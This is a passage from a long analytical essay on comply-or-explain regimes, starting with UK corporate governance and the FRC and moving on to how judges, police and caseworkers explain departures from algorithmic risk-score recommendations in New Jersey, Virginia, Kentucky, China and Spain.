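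CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Search of Good Corporate Governance* (2022) explains that mutual funds can spend little time or money on each company they own, so they and their advisers prefer uniform guidelines that are cheap to apply. The three largest American fund managers, Vanguard, State Street and BlackRock, together cast an average of a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. *Proxy Access and Optimal Standardization in Corporate Governance* similarly argues that investors prefer standard terms for shareholders' rights because unusual ones cost more to deal with.

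Suppose a fund owns shares in 2,000 companies, each with two departures, and an analyst needs ten minutes to judge each explanation. Judging them all would take about 667 hours, or almost 17 working weeks. The fund would pay for all the work but share any benefit with every other shareholder, including rival funds that read nothing. It makes sense for the fund to save money by counting departures instead of reading the explanations, even if this defeats the purpose of asking companies to explain.

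On 16 March, as companies prepared for their annual meetings, the FRC (2026) complained that companies, investors and advisers had become suspicious of departures. It said companies were therefore declaring full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, said that a well-reasoned explanation was "not a red flag". The FRC asks shareholders and proxy advisers, in the accompanying guidance, not to favor strict compliance and to allow in their voting policies for companies that explain a different arrangement well.

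The FRC did not publish figures on how advisers treat explained departures, so its complaint is the informed opinion of a regulator that talks to all sides. The complaint dates back to at least 2005, when the chairman of the publisher Informa wrote to the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organizations ignored explanations, or criticized companies for leaving boxes unticked. An appeal does not reduce the 667 hours, and I don't expect it to change voting policies much by itself. In *Thirty Years and Done*, Cheffins and Reddy (2022) call for Britain to abolish the code, partly because expectations of compliance have grown so much.

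### How counting departures produces over-compliance

Suppose a departure would be worth £500,000 to a company, explaining it would cost £20,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and a large vote against the chair would cost £600,000. If shareholders read explanations and accept good ones, the company departs and gains £480,000. If they vote against every departure, departing would lose the company £120,000, so it complies, and the shareholders' voting has cost it the £480,000 gain.

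Companies that gain least from departing will give in first. This fits what Faure-Grimaud and colleagues saw in Britain, where companies with poor explanations moved to compliance sooner. But companies with good reasons and modest gains will also give in, and their annual reports won't show that they wanted to do something else.

Companies occasionally admit that they are complying to meet other people's expectations. In 2002 the publisher Pearson, which had no senior independent director, told shareholders that it was satisfied with its existing practice, under which the chairman had to share any shareholder's complaint with the other directors. It then announced that it would appoint a senior independent director anyway, "recognising the appetite to formalise these processes". The appointment may have done some good and probably did little harm, but Pearson did not claim to need it.

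### When the reader is a manager

An agency that uses AI advice can easily show managers each person's override rate. Suppose one caseworker overrides 12% of recommendations, her colleagues override 5%, and her manager asks to discuss it. If the manager reads her notes first, the meeting may be useful, since the notes might show that she handles more families whose records are out of date. If the manager looks only at the percentage, the caseworker will learn to override only when she is most certain.

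A manager of ten caseworkers has less excuse for not reading explanations than a fund invested in 2,000 companies, because the manager has far fewer to read and knows the work. The override rate is still useful for choosing which explanations to read, as long as the manager also asks about any caseworker who never overrides the AI.

Managers may also do what Morrison's shareholders did and judge by results instead of reasons. A caseworker whose cases have gone well can give "professional judgement" as the reason for overrides for years without anyone objecting, while a colleague whose case ended badly has to defend every override. This is unfair to the colleague and a poor way to find bad judgement. Suppose a careful caseworker overrides the system twenty times a year and a child later comes to serious harm in 2% of those cases, while a careless one overrides it just as often and the rate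 is 4%. In any given year, the careful caseworker has about a 33% chance of at least one such case, and the careless one has a 44% chance of none.

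## Does it help when a regulator checks the explanations?

The FRC's checks seem to have made British companies more honest about departing from the code, but have done much less to improve the reasons they give. Every year since 2020, the FRC has read the annual reports of a new sample of 100 companies of different sizes and published its findings. It can praise or criticise an explanation, but it cannot make a company write a better one. Some regulators elsewhere have more power.

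### The FRC's verdicts since 2020

In November 2020 the FRC rated four of 74 explanations as high quality. Its chief executive, Sir Jon Thompson, wrote in a foreword quoted in IAS Plus' *FRC disappointed with the response to the 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020) that "much of what we have analysed is formulaic". In February 2021 the FRC published guidance with five criteria for a good explanation. The code already contained a similar list, which the FRC had quoted to the European Commission in 2015, according to Board Agenda.

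Many companies were still writing their annual reports when the guidance came out, so it could have influenced those reports. But the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) found that most explanations still lacked supporting information or used boilerplate. The 2022 edition again identified only four good ones. By then companies were declaring more departures, at least 102 based on the FRC's counts for the eight provisions they departed from most. Some companies said when they would comply but not why they had departed.

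In its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023), the FRC saw a "slight improvement" in explanations. A year later, in its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024), it called them often vague. Nine of the 26 companies whose plans it charted did not indicate whether they expected to comply in the near future. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) announced that companies were "increasingly providing clear, meaningful and context-specific explanations", although the review itself was more mixed. Most recently, in *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), the FRC found that some companies explain themselves clearly but quality is "inconsistent and continues to require improvement".

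Readers can't easily tell from these verdicts whether explanations have improved since 2020. The reviews from 2023 to 2025 contain no count of good explanations, and nobody can say how much better or worse "inconsistent" in 2026 is than "room for improvement" in 2023. If the FRC had two people score every explanation against the same criteria each year, and published the scores, readers could follow the trend.

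The FRC's own judgements also vary. In its 2021 guidance, the FRC criticized a board for relying on an explanation from an earlier year. In 2023 it praised Smurfit Kappa, a packaging company, for an explanation that referred readers to the previous year's report for the detailed reasons why its chair was staying beyond nine years. Smurfit Kappa did add an end date, the results of an outside review of the board, and the 93% shareholder vote for the chair. But its main reason for keeping him longer was that he was very good at his job. A year later the FRC wrote that a chair's experience and knowledge are not enough to justify keeping the chair, since any board member should have them. Admiral, an insurer that the FRC had praised in 2022, gave a more specific reason. Its founder had just stepped down as chief executive, and the board wanted continuity while a successor took over.

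### Why the number of departures rose and fell

| FRC review | Companies declaring a departure | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 42 of 100 | First reports under the 2018 code, which had a new provision on pensions |
| November 2021 | 64 of 100 | FRC guidance in February; more companies admitted pension departures |
| November 2022 | 73 of 100 | Pension departures still rising |
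| November 2023 | 63 of 100 | Pension departures at their peak, most of them about to end |
| November 2024 | 28 of 100 | More companies had brought pensions into line |
| November 2025 | 25 of 100 | Last reports under the 2018 code |
| November 2026 | 39 of 100 | First reports under the 2024 code; separate assessment of small companies |

The rise to 73 probably came from companies reporting more honestly. The FRC wrote in 2022 that most of the 58 companies claiming full compliance in 2020 had departed from at least one provision. "Most" of 58 is at least 30. Adding the 42 companies that admitted departures in 2020 gives at least 72 of the 100, about as many as admitted them two years later.

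Pensions are the clearest case. Under the 2018 code, executives' pension contributions, as a share of salary, should be in line with those of the workforce. Many companies could not comply at once because they had signed contracts promising more. In 2020, only 16% of the companies whose pensions were out of line declared a departure from the code. The FRC put the figure at 43% in 2021, after its guidance had singled out this provision. In the 2023 sample, 36 of the 47 companies that should have declared a departure did so, or 77%.

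This is the best evidence that the FRC's checks changed anything, but the FRC can't take all the credit, because shareholders were also pressing companies on pensions at the time. A few companies reported that more than 20% of votes had gone against their pay policy because of pensions. It also matters that pensions are easy to check. Anyone can compare two percentages and see that a company has departed from the code, without judging whether its reason is good.

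The fall from 63 to 28 also had a lot to do with pensions. Of the 36 companies that declared a pension departure in 2023, 31 had complied by the end of 2022 or promised to do so in 2023. The FRC attributed the next year's fall primarily to such changes. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that boards had become less willing to depart from the code, or that the FRC's complaints about poor explanations had pushed them into complying.

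The rise to 39 in 2026 is harder to explain. If nothing had changed, two random samples of 100 companies would differ by 14 or more only about one time in 25, so chance is a possible cause but not the most likely one. The code had changed, and the FRC also looked separately at small companies for the first time and found that they departed slightly more often. Including more of them in the sample would raise the total, but probably not by much. For example, if the number of small companies rose from 20 to 50, and 45% of them departed compared with 35% of the others, the total would rise by only three.

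The guidance that the FRC (2026) published in March 2026 is unlikely to have had much effect yet. Annual reports for December year-ends were beginning to arrive by then, so many boards would have approved their explanations before reading it. Reports published in 2027 will be a fairer test. The guidance may influence companies slowly, through their advisers. *Latest guidance from the UK accounting watchdog*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, tells clients to look for possible departures early and keep records of their reasons, the risks and the expected timescale.

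### What happens to a company with a poor explanation

Usually nothing happens to a company that gives a poor explanation. Giving no reason at all breaks the FCA's listing rules, but a company that gives a vague reason has a good argument that it has complied. In 2020 the FCA reviewed a sample of annual reports for 2016 to 2018 and, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2020), found governance disclosures that were boilerplate in "certain cases" and hardly changed from year to year. It asked companies to consider whether their statements were good enough.

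The FRC writes the code and the guidance but has no fine or similar penalty for a bad explanation. It also does little to embarrass companies. Its guidance named Rolls-Royce as the source of a good explanation but quoted the poor ones anonymously.

In 2021 the government planned to replace the FRC with a stronger body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, and the FRC expected to gain more powers to act against companies that depart from a provision without an effective explanation. It never received those powers, and by early February 2026 Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) was calling the bill "now-abandoned". The government now wants to simplify company reporting instead, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Spring 2026* (2026).

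The FRC has much more power over company accounts. Under the Companies Act 2006 it can require a company, its directors and its auditor to provide information, and it can ask a court to order the company to revise its accounts. It rarely needs a court, because it can begin with a letter that the finance director has to answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC publishes annual review of corporate reporting* reports that the FRC carried out 222 reviews for the 2024/25 season and sent "substantive letters" where it needed more information or explanation to understand a report.

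The share of reviews that led to such letters fell in 2025/26 for the second year running. The FRC's *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026) presents this as a sign of better reporting, but the FRC picks these companies by risk, and a change in how it picks them could also have lowered the share. Accounts are also easier to correct than explanations. Accounting standards specify where a payment belongs in a cash flow statement, one of the most common subjects of the FRC's questions, but no standard specifies whether a company should keep its chair for an eleventh year.

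A regulator could still write to a company with questions about its explanation. It could ask which other candidates the board considered, or what the board meant by "continuity", without deciding whether the chair should leave. People drafting explanations who expected such questions would have a reason to answer them in the explanation itself.

### Stronger systems in Europe

Germany made comply or explain law in section 161 of its Stock Corporation Act. The management and supervisory boards of a listed company must declare every year whether they have followed and will follow the recommendations of the country's corporate governance code. Since 2009 they have also had to give reasons for any departure. That year the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about Deutsche Bank, that shareholders can challenge the annual vote approving the directors' conduct if the declaration was wrong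 on a significant point. A board must also correct its declaration if its practice changes during the year.

Legal enforcement strongly discourages undeclared departures, because a false claim of compliance can lead to a lawsuit. It should also reduce the number of departures left unexplained, which were common in Germany before the statute required reasons. But German courts mainly check whether the declaration is true and complete, so a bland reason is safe, and the threat of a lawsuit makes it more attractive.

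In the Netherlands, a monitoring committee commissions research on how listed companies apply the code, reports on it and proposes revisions. The committee cannot punish anyone, but its strength is that the people who read the explanations can also propose changes to a provision that companies keep rejecting for good reasons. This system was already in place when Hooghiemstra scored Dutch companies' explanations and found that some were less informative than others, so monitoring evidently did not bring every company up to the same standard.

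In Spain, companies use a standard form to mark whether they comply, comply in part or explain for each recommendation. The securities regulator, the CNMV, reviews the forms and can write to a company for clarification. Companies can be penalised for omissions or for false or misleading information in their reports. Spain's system is the closest of these systems to the FRC's reviews of accounts. The form makes it hard to leave out a departure, but its boxes may encourage short, standard answers.

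In 2014 the European Commission issued a recommendation to improve explanations across the EU. The Commission asked companies for much the same information as the FRC's later criteria, and also asked them to explain how they had decided to depart from their code. It called for efficient monitoring in each country, but the recommendation was not binding and left the method to national authorities. The FRC replied in 2015 that the British code already met the recommendation, and promised further monitoring of explanations. Companies evidently already had plenty of instructions when the FRC rated their explanations poorly in 2020.

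The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) goes furthest in judging reasons. The EU created it after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers to the whole financial system. It sends recommendations to governments and financial supervisors, which must either act on them or justify not acting, a procedure known as "act or explain". A team of assessors reads the replies and grades action on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and inaction as either sufficiently or insufficiently explained. For instance, a supervisor might ignore a recommendation on foreign-currency loans because hardly anyone in its country has one, and the assessors could check this against lending figures. If the ESRB finds a justification inadequate, it informs the EU's Council, where the ministers of other governments sit.

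When a regulator checks the explanations, a good one counts as an acceptable alternative to compliance, because somebody has to decide whether it is good. The ESRB can judge explanations because it deals with a few dozen authorities and employs people who understand the subject. But it has the weakness of judging the reasons for rejecting its own advice.

There is little evidence that any of these systems produces better explanations. Countries differ in company ownership, courts and codes as well as in regulators, so comparing Spain with Britain would not isolate the effect of a letter from the CNMV. The British pension figures are more informative because they track one provision under one code, but they measure whether companies admitted departing from it, not how well they explained why.

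### Who should judge the reasons?

Andrew Keay, a law professor at Leeds, argued in *Comply or Explain in Corporate Governance Codes* (2014) that a regulatory body should do more to monitor explanations. The code relies on shareholders to do this, and Keay argued that they had not done it well enough. The evidence on investors in Britain mostly supports his criticism of shareholders. It is less clear that a regulator would judge explanations better, and the FRC's treatment of Smurfit Kappa is a small reason for doubt.

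The FRC objected in 2011, when the European Commission suggested letting regulators intervene over inadequate explanations. According to Hamilton, a legal blogger who summarized the reply, the FRC feared that regulators would take over the shareholders' right to decide whether an explanation was acceptable. It also predicted that companies would ask the regulator in advance whether it would accept a reason, leaving shareholders out. It thought regulators could not begin until people in each market agreed on what counts as an explanation.

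The FRC did want regulators to pick up cases where a company gave no explanation at all. It also suggested that shareholders who had failed to get a proper answer from a company could refer the explanation to the regulator, which could then insist on a better one. The shareholders would still decide whether to accept the departure. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if shareholders read the explanation. By 2021 the FRC was looking forward to powers of its own, so it seems to have become less worried about a regulator overstepping its role.

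The objection that a regulator who checks explanations usurps the shareholders' role mostly fails for AI advice. Shareholders own the company, so it is reasonable to let them accept an unusual board if they want to. A family under investigation did not choose the caseworker or the risk score, cannot leave as a shareholder can by selling shares, and may never see the caseworker's written reasons for an override. A reviewer who examines those reasons is not taking over a job that the family was already doing.

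Waiting for complaints would not be enough either. If a caseworker overrides a high score and closes a case, the parents have no reason to complain, even if the caseworker's reason was poor, and a small child can't. If the caseworker overrides a low score and opens an investigation, the parents may well complain. A reviewer who looked only at complaints would therefore see far more mistaken investigations than mistaken closures, and caseworkers would learn that closing a case is the safer override for them.

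The FRC's worry about asking in advance applies more strongly to a caseworker than to a company, because a caseworker can easily ask a manager whether "the boyfriend has moved out" is an acceptable reason. If this becomes routine, the manager is making the decision without having met the family. An agency may want that for a few serious decisions, but it should then say openly that the manager decides.

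A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking questions before judging an explanation, as the FRC does with accounts. If the note reads "professional judgement", the reviewer asks what the caseworker saw that the recommendation did not reflect. The caseworker may have had a good reason but no time to write it down. The reviewer should also be someone who did not choose or build the system.

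## What happened when judges had to explain departures from guidelines and algorithms?

Appeal courts are close to the kind of reviewer an agency would need, because they did not build the risk score, can ask a judge for better reasons, and can overturn the decision. New Jersey's appeal courts review departures from bail recommendations in this way. Virginia requires judges to give written reasons when they depart from its sentencing guidelines, but poor reasons are not grounds for appeal. In Kentucky, judges only had to say a few words on the phone to explain a departure.

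### New Jersey: an explanation that left out the recommendation

In January 2017 New Jersey largely replaced money bail with a choice between releasing defendants, often on conditions, and detaining them until trial. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts, such as age and past convictions, to score each defendant from one to six on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of committing a new crime. Another set of rules combines these scores with the charge to produce a recommendation. The judge must consider the recommendation but can depart from it, in which case the judge must "provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release".

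*State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a decision of the New Jersey Appellate Division, concerned a judge who broke the rule less than a month after it took effect. The state had charged C.W., who was 20, with attempting to sexually assault an eleven-year-old neighbour. He had the lowest score for risk of missing court and the second lowest for risk of committing new crimes. The recommendation was still against release, and the one-page report contained no reason for it. The scores did not reflect his juvenile record, which included an attempted sexual assault and a three-year sentence in a juvenile facility.

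The trial judge released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring. Six days later the Appellate Division ordered the judge to supply the written explanation the law required. The judge sent a statement within two days. It summarised both sides' arguments, repeated that the state had not proved the need for detention, and mentioned the low scores but not the recommendation. In March the Appellate Division sent the case back for the judge to reconsider and left C.W. in home detention in the meantime.

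The judge may not have realised that the decision departed from the recommendation. The report read "Release Not Recommended", followed by the conditions to impose "If Released", and the Appellate Division suspected that the judge had taken these as two equal options. Court administrators had already changed the wording by the time of the ruling. C.W.'s lawyers also argued that any charge of sexual assault automatically produced a recommendation against release. The Appellate Division replied that a judge must explain a departure from a recommendation "whatever its genesis".

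A conclusion without an argument is hard to rebut, but the judge could still have written something useful, such as "The recommendation seems to follow from the charge alone. His scores are low, and home detention will keep him away from the girl." The Appellate Division could then have asked whether low scores meant much for someone who had spent years in a juvenile facility, and whether home detention would work when the girl lived about 100 feet away.

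The ruling also gave judges an incentive to explain their decisions well. The Appellate Division will overturn a decision with adequate reasons only for an abuse of discretion, such as ignoring a relevant factor, but it owes no such deference when the reasons are inadequate. A judge who explains a departure well therefore keeps more of the power to decide, whereas a British company that explains itself well may lose as many votes as one that doesn't.

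A year later, in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed another judge's reasons one by one, more carefully than most explanations in annual reports are read. The judge had declined to detain a man accused of a road-rage shooting and of carrying 349 bags of heroin, although two assessments recommended against release. The justices agreed that one assessment had wrongly counted the shooting as a pending charge. But they objected that the judge had treated two drug convictions as one, had apparently given little weight to nine missed court dates, and had doubted an informant too early in the case. They sent this case back too.

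The same ruling made it harder for judges to follow some recommendations automatically. Charges such as carjacking and first-degree robbery led to a recommendation against release whatever the defendant's scores. The justices changed the court rules so that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or carries a possible life sentence.

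However, appeal courts hear only the cases that somebody contests. Defendants have a right to appeal against detention, while prosecutors need permission to appeal against a release. If the prosecutor accepts a release, probably nobody will check the judge's explanation for it.

*From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 372 hearings on supervised release in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of monitoring in 16% of them, or about 60. Judges granted most of these requests, so most departures were in the cautious direction, toward more supervision, and the judge could use the prosecutor's reasons for departing.

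Rengifo and colleagues also report that judges deviated from the required process in 39% of hearings, meaning that they shortened the review, for instance by not telling the defendant the risk scores or the monitoring conditions. This figure is not the share of recommendations that judges rejected. Older defendants and most Latinx defendants were more likely to get a shortened review. A judge who skips these steps leaves the defendant with little to challenge, even when the judge follows the recommendation.

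### Virginia: written reasons that nobody can appeal

Virginia's sentencing guidelines recommend a range for each felony, based largely on past sentences. Judges may go outside the range if they write a reason on the worksheet. In its 2025 annual report, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted 17,867 usable cases for the year to June. Judges stayed within the guidelines in 81.4% of them and departed in 3,326. The departures were split about evenly between more lenient and harsher sentences.

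The 81.4% agreement rate overstates how often judges accept the original range. Since 2021, a judge who finds that a defendant showed remorse, accepted responsibility or gave substantial help to the authorities can tick a box that lowers the bottom of the range, often to zero. Judges ticked it in 17.8% of cases, and just over half of those would otherwise have counted as departures. Without the box, the rate would have been about nine percentage points lower. The remorse may be real, but the judge now ticks a box instead of writing a reason, and the Commission records the sentence as agreement.

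In Virginia, defendants cannot appeal on the grounds that a judge gave a poor reason, or none, for departing from the guidelines. A 2022 bill in Virginia's legislature would have required judges to "adequately explain" the sentence and let defendants appeal if they did not, but it failed to pass both houses, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2022). The Commission could only encourage judges to be as detailed as possible. It also struggled to get basic facts. It had introduced a new page of case details the year before, and 49% of drug cases arrived without the type of drug.

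Legislators decide every eight years whether to reappoint judges, and since 2009 the judges' evaluations have formally included compliance with the guidelines. Judges therefore have a reason to avoid departures and little reason to explain them well, which could lead them to comply too often. The change does not seem to have had much effect, since compliance was already around 80% in 2000 and has stayed close to that level. Perhaps the guideline range is wide enough that most judges rarely want to leave it.

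Virginia has also used departures to improve its guidelines. Judges followed its separate guidelines for probation violations in only 55% of cases between 2014 and 2018, and the Commission concluded that many judges were dissatisfied with them. It studied the sentences judges had imposed and rewrote the guidelines. In the second half of 2021, judges followed the new version in about 80% of cases, excluding cases where a new law capped the sentence.

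### How Virginia added a risk score without a duty to explain

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders to probation, treatment or shorter jail terms. The Commission built a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences, and introduced it statewide in 2002. Defendants who score below a cutoff are marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the worksheet.

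The Commission did not replace the prison range with this recommendation. It widened the set of permitted sentences to include both. Suppose the guidelines recommend 12 to 18 months in prison:

| Sentence | Score above the cutoff | Score below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probation with drug treatment | Judge must write a reason | No reason needed |
| 14 months in prison | No reason needed | No reason needed, though the recommendation is for diversion |
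| 30 months in prison | Judge must write a reason | Judge must write a reason |

A judge can therefore send a low-risk defendant to prison for 14 months, against the recommendation, and the Commission will count this as compliance.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Below the cutoff, the judge sees a recommendation for diversion and doesn't have to write a reason for choosing it. Either change could have caused these differences, so they can't be credited entirely to the prediction.

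Many judges still ignored the score. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan quote one judge who said, "I also don't go to psychics." They found that only 42% of low-risk defendants received an alternative sentence in 2016, with rates for individual judges ranging from 7% to 85%.

Garrett and Monahan also found a more useful explanation, which was that a strong majority of the judges they surveyed lacked adequate alternatives to prison in their area. Alternative sentences were more common where there were more treatment services. If judges had given a short reason in each of the other 58% of cases, the state might have learned without a survey where it needed more treatment places.

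The score did not achieve what the legislature wanted. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall change in how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the reason was that judges disagreed with the score about young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. A judge could defend that leniency openly in one sentence. The score increased young defendants' chance of being locked up by four percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict adherence would have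 reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

The racial differences are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. They also found, as Lumbroso (2026) highlights in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso argues that because judges didn't have to give reasons for most of these choices, nobody could examine them individually, and the pattern emerged only from a statistical study years later.

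Lumbroso accepts that written reasons might not have narrowed the gap. No judge would have given race as a reason, and each explanation might have looked sensible on its own. A reviewer would have had to compare many explanations to see, for example, whether judges accepted "has a steady job" as grounds for leniency more often when the defendant was white.

### Kentucky: who gets the blame

Kentucky judges often decide bail within minutes, during a phone call with a pretrial officer, who is a court employee. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases. Judges had previously released 32% of all defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

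"Flight risk" is close to boilerplate as a reason for overriding the score. The score already included the chance that the defendant would miss court, and the overall risk was low or moderate. From the phrase, a reader learns that the judge disagreed, but not what the judge knew that the score left out.

Even so, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which covers about 131,000 cases, found that releases without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. The recommendation gave most judges no new information about the defendant, since they had already been using the same risk levels in about 80% of cases.

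Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Judges have a reason to be harsh, because the mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person they detained would have caused no trouble. A judge who followed a recommendation to release someone, however, can blame the legislature that made it.

In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

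*p* × *B* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, *B* is the blame the judge would then face, and *D* is the expected cost to the judge of detaining someone. Suppose *D* is 1 and *B* is 10. The judge will release anyone with a risk below 10%. If the recommendation reduces *B* to 6, the judge will release anyone below about 17%. The judge's opinion of each defendant has not changed, but everyone between 10% and 17% now goes home without paying.

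Blame can also push judges towards detention. A Milwaukee prosecutor set low bail for a man who later killed someone, and faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little, so the public attention did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

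Kentucky introduced the duty to explain and the recommendation together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the duty. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason, but a two-word reason is so easy to give that fear of blame seems the likelier cause. A longer written explanation could add to the blame, since a journalist could quote it if the case went wrong.

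An earlier version of the study, Albright (2023), also found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others did. If judges can easily override lenient recommendations and do so more often for some groups, those groups are treated more harshly.

### Are judges right to depart?

If most overrides make decisions worse, a duty that discourages them may be worth having even when nobody reads the reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of judges making bail decisions in an American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

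The better judges seem to have noticed different things from the weaker ones. Angelova and colleagues used details from the case reports to find out what these were, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how someone will behave before trial. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people, and these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

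If they do hold, written reasons would be useful data. A court could check which reasons tend to accompany good overrides. If it found that "lives out of state" predicts almost nothing, it could tell its judges so and leave alone those who cite aggravating circumstances. A rule that only made overriding more tedious would discourage judges from overriding for either reason.

Other evidence is more favourable to judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. The PSA alone made more errors than judges alone and recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. Judges should probably override a tool like that fairly freely. Whether overrides help depends on the tool as well as the judge, so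 no agency can assume the 90% figure applies to its own system.

Predictive accuracy is a better test of overrides in bail cases than in sentencing. The legal question in bail is mainly whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, so it is fair to judge overrides by those outcomes. In sentencing, a judge may agree that a young defendant is likely to reoffend but still think prison undeserved, and a study of accuracy would count the override as a mistake.

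Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects on judges at most, and they see no sign of automation bias. But most of these tools are simple checklists that give a judge a number or a tick. Current AI systems can also write a fluent argument for their advice, and a judge may find such advice harder to reject.

### Do judges give their real reasons?

Judges may not know, or may not report, what decided a case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees using only a few facts can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. Older studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found similar results. In one bail experiment, a two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the judges decided. American federal judges list up to thirteen factors when they decide whether one trademark is confusingly similar to another, but only two appear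 to affect the outcome.

A judge can decide well using few factors, since simple rules can predict well. But if a judge decides on the charge alone and then writes about family ties, employment and character, the appeal court ends up reviewing reasons that didn't affect the decision. An appeal court can tell whether the stated reasons are lawful and fit the evidence, but it can't tell from one case whether they made any difference. With a few hundred cases from the same judge, a statistician could test whether defendants with jobs fared better.

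### China: when the reader is also the boss

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges in China had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice, which would be a comply or explain rule for a whole country's courts. The newspaper's source was an article in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering by Xu Jianfeng, who headed the information centre of the Supreme People's Court. Xu described a national network that suggests relevant laws and similar cases to judges and helps them draft documents.

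The network exists, but judges nationwide probably don't have to justify every disagreement with it. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases, and its output serves only as a reference. Users may also decline its help or stop using it at any time. Judges who are free to switch the system off can hardly be required to explain each suggestion they reject, though a local court could have stricter rules.

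Chinese judges have a duty to explain that does not depend on AI. Under rules from 2020, if one side relies on a guiding case (a past decision that the top court has selected as a model), the judge must state in the judgment whether the court followed it and why. The parties can use this explanation on appeal. Judges who want to break with their own court's earlier decisions may also have to take the matter to senior colleagues before ruling, and those colleagues can change the outcome before the parties hear of it.

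The effect of a duty to explain AI overrides could depend on who reads the explanation and when. In New Jersey, the judge decides first, both sides can read the reasons, and an appeal court hears both sides and must give its own reasons. A court president could instead receive the explanation privately, before the judgment comes out. If that president had also chosen the system and had a say in the judge's promotion, the judge would soon learn which overrides the president dislikes. The president could then influence thousands of cases by adjusting the recommendations, without giving any judge an order, and defendants would have no document showing that this had happened.

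## What happened when police and caseworkers could override a risk score?

Hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county rejected about a third of a child-protection score's strongest recommendations, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Spanish police officers reportedly changed a domestic-violence score in only 5% of cases. How often people override a score therefore depends on more than how difficult the rules make it. The time they have, the blame they might face and what they know about the case from other sources seem to matter at least as much.

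### Spain: officers may raise the risk level but not lower it

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets the current levels at low, medium, high and extreme, and requires the police to take certain protective measures at each. The Interior Ministry dropped an older level, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks.

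Officers who have seen the level may raise it because of signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they may not lower it. The level can still fall later, because officers reassess active cases regularly, at least once a week when the risk is high. The clause that lets officers raise the level does not require a written reason. However, Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, writes that officers who disagree with VioGén have to justify themselves in an extra report. His source dates from 2022, so he may be describing the older version.

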